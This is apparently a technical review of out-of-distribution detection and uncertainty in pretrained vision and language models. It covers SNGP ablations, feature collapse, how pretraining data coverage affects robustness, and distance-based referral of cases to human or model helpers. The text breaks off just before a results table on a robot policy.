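Prompt learning can improve CLIP's OOD detection without changing the image backbone, by adjusting the text inputs that represent each class. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) found that this moved the nearest class representation closer to ID images and farther from OOD images. The image features stayed the same, so they already contained a difference between ID and OOD images that the original class descriptions had obscured.

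*LoRA-BAM* (2025) builds a detector from the adapter. It records the vectors Av inside the LoRA layers for the fine-tuning data, encloses them in boxes, and rejects questions whose vectors fall outside them. On a model fine-tuned to answer medical questions, it rejected more questions from other subjects than a Mahalanobis-based method did. But each vector has only r numbers and omits any difference between inputs that A maps to zero, even if the frozen weights W preserve it. A detector that also used the frozen features would not miss these differences. LoRA keeps the original weights available, so computing those features requires a second pass through the network but not a second copy of the backbone.

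## Whether distance-aware training still helps a pretrained model

Fine-tuning can remove information from a pretrained backbone, and distance-aware training is meant to prevent this. To test whether it still helps a pretrained model, an experiment has to change the training method and keep the backbone the same. Comparing a frozen DINOv3 with an older network trained with SNGP, for example, would mix the effect of the training method with the effects of differences in data, size and architecture.

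### The SNGP ablation on BERT

Liu and colleagues, who introduced SNGP, ran such an experiment on BERT. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on the 150 supported intents of CLINC150 in four ways, with and without spectral normalization, and with an ordinary or a Gaussian process head. The table gives averages over ten training runs:

| Fine-tuning | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
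| Ordinary | 0.897 | 0.024 | 96.5% |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.922 | 0.037 | 95.4% |
| Gaussian process head only | 0.941 | 0.075 | 95.9% |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.969 | 0.014 | 96.6% |

Together, the two changes raised the AUROC by 0.072. The Gaussian process head contributed 0.044 or 0.047 and spectral normalization 0.028 or 0.025, depending on which is added first, so the head accounts for a little over 60% of the gain. Spectral normalization's contribution is less certain because it is not much larger than the AUROCs' reported margins of 0.01 to 0.02.

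Calibration shows a different pattern. Either change alone made the calibration error worse, and only the combination improved it.

SNGP also slightly outperformed an ensemble of ten BERT models, which had an AUROC of 0.964. But a better backbone can bring as large a gain. Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on CLINC150 without any distance-aware training, and it matched SNGP when they used softmax confidence and beat it when they used the Mahalanobis distance. The two studies used different training settings, so this comparison is approximate.

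#### What the normalization constrained

The ablation does not test a constrained backbone, because Liu and colleagues normalized only BERT's pooler, a single layer that transforms the classification token's final vector before it reaches the head. In an appendix to the original conference paper, they explain that they did not normalize the transformer layers because they thought training on masked words had already made BERT good at preserving distances, and that further constraints might harm its predictions. Their conclusion leaves open whether pretraining helps a network meet the two-sided condition.

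Normalizing the pooler cannot prevent feature collapse. The pooler computes tanh(Wh + b) from the token's vector h, with no residual connection. Bounding the largest singular value of W limits how much the layer can stretch distances, but W can still map some directions to zero.

The benefit may instead come from the tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs. Inputs of 3 and 5 give outputs of 0.995 and 0.9999, a difference of only 0.005. If normalization divides W by five, and b is zero, the inputs become 0.6 and 1, and the outputs differ by 0.22. Normalization would then keep tanh from nearly erasing the difference in the last step before the head. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

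The appendix lists 40 epochs and a step size of 0.00005 for SNGP, compared with 150 epochs and 0.0001 for "the original BERT model". If the ordinary model in the ablation used the longer schedule, part of SNGP's advantage could also come from gentler fine-tuning.

### The same ablation without pretraining

If pretraining made spectral normalization unnecessary, the technique should help more in networks trained from scratch. Liu and colleagues' journal results do not show this. They trained a Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra channels, on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and used softmax confidence as the score:

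| Reference and OOD set | Ordinary | Normalization only | Gaussian process only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |

Spectral normalization made almost no difference here, apart from a gain of 0.011 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN that is within the reported margin. It did help a small convolutional network identify DNA from unknown bacteria. The AUROC was 0.640 with ordinary training, 0.658 with spectral normalization alone, 0.654 with the Gaussian process head alone and 0.672 with both.

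The earlier conference paper found a larger benefit on images. With CIFAR-100 as the reference and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, adding normalization to the Gaussian process head raised the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection, from 0.746 to 0.801. That experiment used the score

u = K / (K + Σ_k exp(f_k))

where K is the number of classes and f_k are the logits. Unlike softmax confidence, this score depends on how large the logits are. The choice of score could therefore explain part of the discrepancy, although the two papers also differ in other settings.

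Even where normalization helped image networks, the distance-preservation theorem does not explain why. The theorem requires each residual branch to stretch distances by a factor below 1, but Liu and colleagues set the limit for the Wide ResNet to 6 because tighter limits hurt accuracy. Their method also controls a convolution's norm only imprecisely. They acknowledge that another mechanism may explain the improvement.

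### Residual connections, constraints and pretraining data

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) varied these design choices more widely in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*. They used two heads, DUE and NatPN. DUE is the Gaussian process method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, and NatPN estimates the density of the training features with a flexible neural network.

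One study compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections, and with residual connections plus spectral normalization. Using both constraints reduced feature collapse, but most of the reduction came from the residual connections. The constraints improved detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They did not improve it significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

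The constraints also reduced accuracy on shifted data. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that forcing a network to keep features irrelevant to the task can introduce spurious correlations. For example, a digit classifier that keeps colour information may make more mistakes when the test digits are coloured.

Another remedy, training the network to reconstruct its input from its features, did not prevent collapse. In toy examples, features that did not help classification still disappeared completely.

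Nearly all pretrained transformers already have residual connections, which gave most of the protection. These connections don't guarantee protection, however, because a block computes x + g(x) and so removes any direction along which g(x) = −x.

#### Pretrained encoders

Charpentier and colleagues also changed the data used to pretrain a ResNet-50, then trained it together with each head on CIFAR-100. The AUROCs are averages over five OOD sets:

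| Pretraining data | DUE | NatPN | Accuracy with DUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.858 | 72.4% |
| 10% of CIFAR-100 | 0.724 | 0.785 | 63.9% |
| All of CIFAR-100 | 0.817 | 0.769 | 76.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.902 | 0.891 | 82.4% |

Only pretraining on ImageNet helped both heads. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 itself lowered NatPN's AUROC by 0.089, so an extra round of training does not explain the gain from ImageNet. Adding noise to the CIFAR-100 pretraining images also lowered accuracy and detection with both heads. The breadth and quality of the pretraining data evidently matter, as they did in the experiments on larger backbones.

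Other choices mattered less. With DUE, five kernels gave AUROCs between 0.757 and 0.762 on CIFAR-100. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a Swin transformer raised accuracy from 82.4% to 86.9% but left the AUROC at about 0.90.

Training the encoder and head together usually worked better than training a head on a frozen encoder. This result comes from a ResNet-18 pretrained only on CIFAR-100, so it does not imply that a frozen DINOv3 would also be worse.

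The experiments on constraints also used a ResNet-18, while the ImageNet comparison used a ResNet-50. Together, these experiments show that broad pretraining helps and that constraints often don't, but they don't show whether constraints add anything after broad pretraining.

### Why large transformers are hard to constrain

Spectral normalization limits the norms of the weight matrices, but this is not enough to limit how sensitive an attention layer is to changes in its input. The layer compares tokens by multiplying their vectors together, so its sensitivity depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

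Consider a layer in which every token is a single number and every weight equals 1, so spectral normalization with a limit of 1 would change nothing. The input has three tokens with values q, R and −R. The output at the first token is an average of the three values, weighted by exp(q · value):

output = [q·exp(q²) + R·exp(qR) − R·exp(−qR)] / [exp(q²) + exp(qR) + exp(−qR)]

At q = 0, the slope of this function is (1 + 2R²)/3. It is 1 when R = 1, 67 when R = 10 and 6,667 when R = 100. Because R can be arbitrarily large, no finite constant bounds how much dot-product attention can stretch distances. The usual proof that a residual block preserves distances requires a bound below 1, so that proof does not apply to dot-product attention.

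Most transformers normalize token vectors before attention, which limits their length and gives a finite bound. But layer normalization divides a vector's deviations from its mean by √(variance + ε), so with the common choice ε = 0.00001, it can magnify small differences by up to 316 times. A bound that allows for this in every layer would be far too loose to guarantee that distances are preserved.

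#### Rescaling pretrained weights

A pretrained model also learned its weights without these limits, and rescaling those weights changes the function it computes. If normalization divides both matrices that produce the attention scores by 10, the scores shrink by a factor of 100. Two tokens with original scores of 5 and 0 then receive 51.2% and 48.8% of the attention, instead of 99.3% and 0.7%.

Further training could adapt the other weights to the change, but fine-tuning on a small dataset may not restore everything the model learned in pretraining. Imposing the limits from the start avoids this problem but requires a new, expensive pretraining run. A controlled comparison would need two runs, one with the limits and one without.

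#### Constraining an adapter

Constraining only a low-rank adapter would be cheaper. Suppose spectral normalization keeps the largest singular value of BA, the adapter's addition to the frozen weights W, at or below c. For any difference v between two inputs to the layer,

‖(W + BA)v‖ ≥ ‖Wv‖ − c‖v‖

If the pretrained layer maps a difference of length 1 to one of length 0.5, and c = 0.2, then the difference still has length at least 0.3 after fine-tuning. An unconstrained adapter could reduce that length to zero.

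This bound protects only differences that the pretrained layer already preserves well. If Wv has length 0.1, for example, the adapter can still cancel it. The bound also applies to only one linear layer at a time, and attention between the layers can magnify or shrink the differences that remain. Constraining adapters could therefore limit the damage from fine-tuning, but it would not make the whole model distance aware.

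### SNGP on medical images

SNGP can produce large gains when there is no pretraining. Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to classify white blood cells. These are AUROCs based on softmax confidence:

| OOD set | Ordinary training | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells from another laboratory | 0.957 | 0.981 |
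| Plaques in brain tissue | 0.613 | 0.992 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.394 | 0.998 |
| Heart tissue | 0.386 | 1.000 |

Accuracy on the blood cells was nearly the same with ordinary training (98.4%) and SNGP (98.1%). The ordinary network was often more confident about heart tissue than about blood cells, and SNGP eliminated this problem.

The gains were smaller for a network trained on brain plaques. On colorectal tissue, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.845. Neither method flagged plaques from a second dataset as unfamiliar. Meleti and Nirschl consider this unsurprising because the two datasets share a task and labels.

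The largest gains are on clearly different kinds of tissue. Pretrained features may already separate these, as frozen DINOv2 features separated other domains in Domain Bench. Meleti and Nirschl did not test a pretrained backbone or separate the effect of spectral normalization from that of the Gaussian process head. They also did not compute a Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary network's features, so those features could contain differences that the network's uncertainty scores missed.

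Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, did include pretrained models in their tests of TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer. On Inception-v3, a convolutional network, SNGP alone raised accuracy per patient from 84.3% to 87.5%. TRUECAM also reduced error rates when large pathology models such as UNI and CONCH were used as image encoders with small classifiers on top. But TRUECAM combines SNGP with a filter for ambiguous image regions and a procedure that declines uncertain cases, so the lower error rates do not show that distance-aware training improved the pretrained features.

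### Compressing classes with a centre loss

Some training methods do the opposite of preserving distances. A centre loss adds a penalty on the squared distance between each training example's features and a learned centre for its class:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ_i ‖z_i − c_{y_i}‖²

where z_i are the features of example i and c_{y_i} is the centre of its class. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without this penalty. The penalty improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. The OOD sets were SVHN, fifty CIFAR-100 classes and random noise.

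Training can tighten classes without making detection worse. Suppose the features within a class have a standard deviation of 1 and an unfamiliar input lies 5 units from the class mean. If training shrinks the standard deviation to 0.2 and the distance to 1, the input is still five standard deviations away, so its Mahalanobis distance is unchanged. Detection gets worse if the distance shrinks by a larger factor than the standard deviation. For example, if the distance fell to 0.5 instead, the input would be only 2.5 standard deviations away.

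Ray attributes the loss to smaller margins between classes and a distorted covariance. The drop is modest and was measured on a small network without large-scale pretraining. Ray's detector also learned from 5,000 SVHN images, which inflates both AUROCs, but the comparison remains useful because both versions used those images.

### The missing comparisons

None of these studies fine-tunes a current large backbone with and without constraints on its hidden layers. The most informative experiment would fine-tune one model, such as DINOv3 or Qwen3, both ways with an ordinary head and with a Gaussian process head, then compute Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances on all four versions. If ordinary fine-tuning followed by a Mahalanobis score matched the constrained model, the constraints would be unnecessary for that task.

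A linear classifier trained to separate ID from OOD features could then show whether the constraints preserve more information or only make the existing information easier to measure. The BERT results don't settle this, because the normalized pooler could have improved detection without changing what the backbone retained.

These studies also do not compare pretraining runs with and without distance constraints, or LoRA with and without a limit on the adapter's norm. The pretraining comparison would test most directly whether scale replaces distance-aware training, but the adapter comparison would take far less compute. The closest existing result comes from Yang and colleagues' teacher-guided fine-tuning, which tries to preserve pretrained information without constraining distances. It barely helped DINOv2 detect inputs from other domains.

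## Inputs already covered by pretraining, and accuracy under shift

The experiments so far mostly call an input out-of-distribution if it does not come from the task dataset. But a large backbone has often seen similar inputs in pretraining and may handle them well. The term OOD therefore runs together three separate questions:

- Is the input new to the task data?
- Is it new to the pretraining data?
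- Is the model likely to answer it wrongly?

Suppose a classifier has a frozen backbone pretrained on web images and a head trained on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs. These inputs illustrate the combinations that matter most:

| Input | New to task data? | New to pretraining data? | Likely wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | No | No | No |
| Photograph of a small dog that looks like a cat | No | No | Yes |
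| Pencil sketch of a dog | Yes | No | No |
| Photograph of an airplane | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sharp outline of a dog from a new kind of sensor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noisy image from the same sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The head always misclassifies the airplane because it can only choose between cat and dog. An input can also resemble the task data but not the pretraining data, for instance if a hospital trains a head on scans from a machine whose images never appeared on the web.

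Distance from the task data shows at best whether an input is new to the task. It can flag both the sketch and the airplane, although only the airplane leads to an error. Confidence scores can be low even for in-distribution inputs. For example, ImageNet photographs with objects from several classes get low confidence because more than one label fits. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

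Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on a second collection of sentence pairs, SNLI. Confidence scores classified more than 95% of the pairs as in-distribution, which they count as a failure. But SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, so BART's confidence may often be justified.

Some benchmarks even label task data as OOD. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces poor near-OOD results to a benchmark that treated a class as OOD although the model was trained on it and the detector's reference data included examples of it.

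### OOD images that resemble the pretraining data

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested whether coverage in pretraining makes out-of-distribution (OOD) images harder to detect. They froze backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1k and trained linear heads on other datasets, such as CIFAR-100. For covered OOD images, they used held-out photographs from the ImageNet classes used in pretraining, leaving out classes that overlapped with the task. For uncovered OOD images, they used low-resolution pictures that look unlike ImageNet.

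The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-100 as the reference. Pretraining covered ImageNet-30, which has 30 ImageNet classes, but not CIFAR-10. BYOL, MoCo v2 and DINO are pretraining methods that don't use labels.

| Backbone and pretraining | Accuracy | CIFAR-10, softmax | ImageNet-30, softmax | ImageNet-30, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 73.8% | 0.739 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
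| ResNet-50, BYOL | 76.5% | 0.729 | 0.725 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 0.692 | 0.492 | 1.000 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 75.7% | 0.757 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| ViT-S, DINO | 76.5% | 0.733 | 0.566 | 1.000 |

With softmax confidence, pretraining without labels made the covered images much harder to detect but hardly affected accuracy or the detection of CIFAR-10. Switching to the energy score lowered MoCo v2's AUROC on ImageNet-30 further, to 0.349.

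Miyai and colleagues explain this by how the features cluster. Supervised pretraining pulls images of the same class together, so each ImageNet class forms a compact group that tends to stay outside the regions the new head assigns to its own classes. Pretraining without labels does not group images by class, so the images it covered are scattered, and some land well inside a region that the head labels with confidence. The explanation is plausible, but Miyai and colleagues illustrate it with a schematic drawing, so it is less well supported than the detection results.

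The nearest-neighbour column rules out feature collapse, because the same frozen features separate the two sets almost perfectly, and the linear head hides the difference. However, CIFAR images have only 32 by 32 pixels and look blurred when enlarged, so nearest neighbours may be detecting sharpness instead of new classes. Caltech-101, a set of ordinary photographs, is a fairer test. On its covered images, nearest neighbours reached 0.964 with MoCo v2, compared with 0.854 for softmax confidence. With the supervised ResNet-50, the two scores were nearly equal (0.979 and 0.975).

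CLIP had the same weakness. With CIFAR-100 as the reference, softmax confidence detected ImageNet-30 with an AUROC of 0.680 on CLIP's ViT-B and 0.934 on a supervised ViT-B. But Miyai and colleagues assume that CLIP's 400 million web images cover most natural photographs, so they had no photographs outside that coverage for comparison. The lower AUROC could therefore come from a general weakness of linear heads on CLIP features rather than from pretraining coverage.

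Coverage can also help detection. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) found that pretraining raised the AUROC of softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 against several OOD sets, for example from 0.874 to 0.910 on Places365. Miyai and colleagues note that this early work used only supervised pretraining and then fine-tuned the whole network. This result and the advantage of the ImageNet-21k models in Li and colleagues' comparison both fit the clustering explanation, since pretraining with labels gives the covered classes their own clusters.

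None of these studies pretrains the same backbone with and without the OOD classes, which would isolate the effect of coverage. Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by leaving out large pretrained models. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) excluded models such as CLIP from a comparison of 40 detection methods because their pretraining data probably included the public test images or similar ones.

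### Early evidence on accuracy under shift

If pretraining covers many kinds of input, it should also make predictions more accurate when inputs change but the task stays the same. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues tested this on seven language datasets in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020). They fine-tuned BERT on transcripts of telephone calls to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 81.4% accurate on new telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. In a test of sentence similarity, an older recurrent network's performance fell by more than 35% under shift, while RoBERTa's rose slightly.

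Larger versions of BERT did not have a smaller performance gap between familiar and shifted text. RoBERTa, pretrained on more data, was more robust than the large BERT. But the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because the GloVe word vectors used in some of the weaker models were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues measured OOD detection separately from accuracy. Pretrained transformers were better at both, but still did not cleanly separate familiar text from OOD text.

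For images, the best-known evidence came from CLIP. OpenAI's ViT-B version correctly classified 63.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 42.3% of ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. A model trained only on ImageNet that is 68% accurate on photographs typically classifies about 14% of the sketches correctly.

Drawings are rare in ImageNet but plentiful on the web. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage on popular robustness tests did not carry over to others, and suggested that CLIP's pretraining data may have overlapped with the popular tests.

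### Removing similar images and whole styles

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this suspicion by retraining CLIP. They started with about 200 million images from LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was. The remaining data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet's training set is.

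Removing 8.3 million training images similar to those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that dataset from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model would be expected to score 14%, so CLIP's original advantage was about 36 points, and the removed images accounted for only about 15% of it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test images does not explain most of CLIP's robustness.

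But the procedure left many drawings in the training data. A follow-up by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 6.4% of the images left after removing those similar to any of six test sets were renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. That is more than 11 million images. The follow-up removed the style itself. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to recognize natural images and renditions, and kept 57 million images that were almost certainly natural. They then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of that size and tested it on cleaned benchmarks:

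| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none, while accuracy on natural images did not fall. The middle row is the best control because it differs from the top row only in the replaced images. Models trained only on natural images, with training sets of 4 to 57 million images, consistently had about 40% of the accuracy of ordinary CLIP models on most rendition sets. The researchers expect the same at larger scales, though these models are small by current standards.

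The 2023 and 2024 measurements are compatible, although the follow-up presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion. The 2023 experiment could remove sketches of dogs that resembled the test images but leave sketches of cats, so CLIP could still learn how drawings look from the cat sketches and how dogs look from photographs. The 2024 experiment removed nearly all drawings, and CLIP mostly lost its ability to recognize drawn objects. Pretraining therefore seems to need examples of a style, but not of every object in that style.

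*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that training CLIP on a wider variety of styles improved its accuracy on a style it had not seen, but it was still less accurate than models that had seen similar images. Adding related styles helped most. For example, clip art was the most useful addition for recognizing sketches, and vice versa.

Pretraining data can also cover the corruptions used in robustness tests. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that images throughout LAION have blur, noise and compression damage like that in ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test. So they built six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web, such as replacing parts of a photograph with small pictures of similar colour. Most of the 58 models they tested did much worse on these than on ImageNet-C, but the best models matched or outperformed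 the best of 19 human participants. Some large pretrained models can therefore cope with distortions they have probably never seen, so coverage does not explain all of their robustness.

### When robustness hides a shift

If an encoder gives a sketch and a photograph of the same dog identical features, a classifier can use those features to label both correctly, but nothing computed from them can detect the change in style. Contrastive pretraining encourages this kind of invariance to the changes that its augmentations make.

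Suppose a backbone outputs two features, one for content and one for style, which are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the task photographs. A photograph of a dog has features (2, 0), and a sketch of the same dog has features (2, 8). A head that uses only the first feature gives both images the same prediction. Their squared Mahalanobis distances from the mean are 4 and 68, so the detector still flags the sketch. If the backbone instead maps the sketch to (2, 0), the prediction stays the same, but the sketch's squared distance falls to 4, the same as the photograph's.

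A model can therefore classify sketches accurately whether its detection of the new style is good or useless. The first backbone preserves information, but a system that rejects inputs with large distances would also reject the correctly classified sketch. Li and colleagues argue that developers have to choose between handling such shifts and flagging them. Convolutional networks and augmentations are designed to keep predictions the same under mild changes, so those predictions are a poor signal that a change has occurred.

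Ignoring style can help detect new classes. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (2025) aims to score only an object's core features, not its style, so that a familiar object in a new style does not cause a false alarm.

#### Training a classifier to be uncertain

The conflict is sharper when training directly encourages uncertainty. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give every class the same probability on a set of OOD images. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images by more than 10%. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found losses of about 15% under slight noise with some leading detection methods. They also proved a lower bound for detectors based on softmax confidence, which amounts to

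error on shifted inputs ≥ C − √(2(R − log K)) − 2d

Here K is the number of classes, C is a constant, and the error is the cross-entropy loss. R is the average cross-entropy between a uniform guess and the model's prediction on new classes. Its minimum is log K, reached when the model's predictions on all new classes are uniform. Reducing R to improve detection raises the lower bound on error for shifted inputs. d measures how differently models of the given type can behave on shifted inputs and new classes. If d is large, the bound places no real limit on accuracy.

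With ten classes, for example, a model that treats noisy images of dogs like unknown objects gives "dog" a probability of only 0.1. Zhang and colleagues avoided the loss of accuracy by training a separate kind of uncertainty to respond to new classes. A distance score on a frozen backbone also leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, so the theorem does not apply.

#### Colour and layers

Even when features retain a shift, the Mahalanobis distance may give it little weight. Anthony and colleagues tested skin-lesion classifiers on images with ink marks that were absent from training. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. They found that colour changes lay mainly along high-variance feature directions. Projecting those directions out of the features reduced this gap for several methods.

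In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) describe a related trade-off between layers of a convolutional network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with tighter class clusters were better at out-of-distribution detection (a correlation of 0.77) but worse at generalization (−0.60). They measured generalization by training a new classifier for new classes, not by testing accuracy on old classes in a new style. They then used one layer for detection and an earlier one for transfer, which suggests that the same features don't have to be used for both.

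### Why task density does not measure pretraining coverage

A density score compares an input with the task data, and pretraining affects the score only by shaping the features. If a single feature has mean 0 in a set of chest X-rays and mean 10 in a set of pet photographs, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, then a dog photograph with value 10 has a squared distance of 100 from the X-ray mean and 0 from the pet mean. Both distances use the same backbone, so neither measures how much the backbone learned about dogs.

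Density can also be high for inputs the backbone has learned little about, because feature collapse could place all scans from an unfamiliar machine close to the reference scans, regardless of the disease they show.

Distance to the pretraining data would be a better indicator of whether pretraining covered an input, and 2023 experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that it can help predict errors. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches least similar to their nearest LAION image, and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates in LAION. These similarities came from another CLIP model's features, so they could miss differences that CLIP ignores.

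The comparison was possible because LAION is public. Most developers of large models do not release their pretraining data, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this makes it hard to guarantee that a model has not seen a test example or a close variant. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the methods best suited to finding partial overlap need access to the data. Other methods look for signs of memorization in a model's outputs, but *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that these signs become much less informative at pretraining scale.

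*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether models favoured the order in which a benchmark's examples were published, which could indicate that they had trained on the published file. Two of 12 combinations of model and benchmark gave a significant result, one of them on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. But an older baseline model showed the same preference, and for both models it vanished when the examples were reordered. The paper attributed the PathVQA result to the way the benchmark groups questions by source slide, not to exposure in pretraining.

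## Using feature distance to decide when to ask for help

A distance score is useful only if it leads to better decisions. A deployed system can act on its own prediction, abstain, or hand the case to a helper, such as a human expert or a stronger model. Unfamiliarity alone is not enough reason to hand over an input, because a model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. In the previous section, the model correctly labeled a pencil sketch of a dog, which was new to the task, but mislabeled a familiar input, the small dog that looks like a cat. The sketch is a counterexample to the claim in the tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) that a model cannot predict correctly outside its training set, which the tutorial uses to justify OOD detection.

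### What a referral gains

Helpers have limited time, so a system usually has a referral budget, the share of cases it may hand over. Let p_i be the model's chance of success on case i and s_i the helper's. If the system refers a set R of its n cases, average success changes by

gain = (1/n) Σ_{i in R} (s_i − p_i)

The gain depends on how much better the helper does on the referred cases, and it is negative if the helper does worse. Take 100 cases and two possible helpers:

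| Cases | Number | Model | Helper A | Helper B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and easy | 60 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Familiar but hard | 20 | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 70% | 95% | 95% |

Helper B does no better than the model on the hard cases, perhaps because the images are too blurred for anyone to read. The model alone gets 79 cases right on average. With a budget of 20 referrals, the expected number of correct answers is:

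| Referred cases | With helper A | With helper B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 82 | 80 |
| The 20 unfamiliar cases | 84 | 84 |
| The 20 likeliest errors | 89 | 79 |

Using a score for likely errors to refer cases to helper A gains twice as much as using a score for unfamiliar cases, but with helper B the error score gains nothing, which is worse than random referral. The two scores would gain equally with helper A if the model succeeded on only 45% of the unfamiliar cases.

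Some evaluations measure accuracy only on the cases the model keeps, as Tran and colleagues did with retina scans. By that measure, referring the cases the model is most likely to get wrong looks better here (89% against 81%), even when sending them to helper B brings no benefit.

### Kernel-variance heads on a robot policy

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) tested distance-based referral on SmolVLA, a small robot policy. SmolVLA receives images from a workspace camera and a wrist camera, a written instruction, and the robot's position readings. A vision-language backbone turns these into features, and a second network, the action expert, uses the features to turn random noise, in ten steps, into a sequence of 50 actions.

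The kernel-variance heads compute the Gaussian process variance from the features of training demonstrations. This variance does not depend on labels, so fitting a head takes one pass of the demonstrations through the policy and one matrix factorization. Adding a head does not change the policy's weights or actions.

The two main heads read the policy at different places:

- KV-CTX reads the backbone's final features. It averages the token vectors of each camera and of the instruction, then appends eight position readings, for a total of 2,888 numbers. It standardizes them, keeps 512 principal components and whitens the result.
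- KV-DEC reads the action expert's last hidden layer at the ninth of the ten steps, always starting from the same noise. It averages over the 50 action tokens, which leaves 480 numbers, and standardizes and whitens them.

Both use covariance shrinkage when whitening, and standardizing first keeps outlier dimensions from distorting it.

They set the bandwidth from distances between demonstrations, which avoids the problem of a fixed bandwidth in many dimensions. For KV-CTX, let r be the median distance from a demonstration to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is the square root of the number of demonstrations, rounded up. The head makes the kernel equal to 0.5 at distance r, so

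ℓ = r / √(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.85 r

With 1,437 demonstrations, k is 38. KV-DEC uses the median distance between all pairs as its bandwidth, so the kernel's value at that distance is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61.

### Comparison with two-policy ensembles

The experiments follow the protocol of *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which introduced an ensemble score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD). VFD measures how differently two separately trained policies turn noise into actions. The GU score also needs two policies.

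The test tasks are the ten household tasks of LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark. At the start, the policy had trained on demonstrations of three of these tasks and of 30 tasks from related benchmarks. Keller and colleagues compared the scores in three uses:

- Ranking tasks. They correlated each task's average uncertainty with the policy's failure rate on it.
- Choosing demonstrations. In each of 15 rounds, the system requested five demonstrations, favouring uncertain tasks and the most uncertain starting situation within each, and then fine-tuned the policy.
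- Referral. The system handed the most uncertain starting situations to a supervisor, a policy with the same architecture that had trained on demonstrations of all the tasks.

They measured referral over all budgets from 0% to 100%. A value of 0 matches random referral, and 1 matches an oracle that knows the supervisor's gain on every case. The table gives averages over three training runs:

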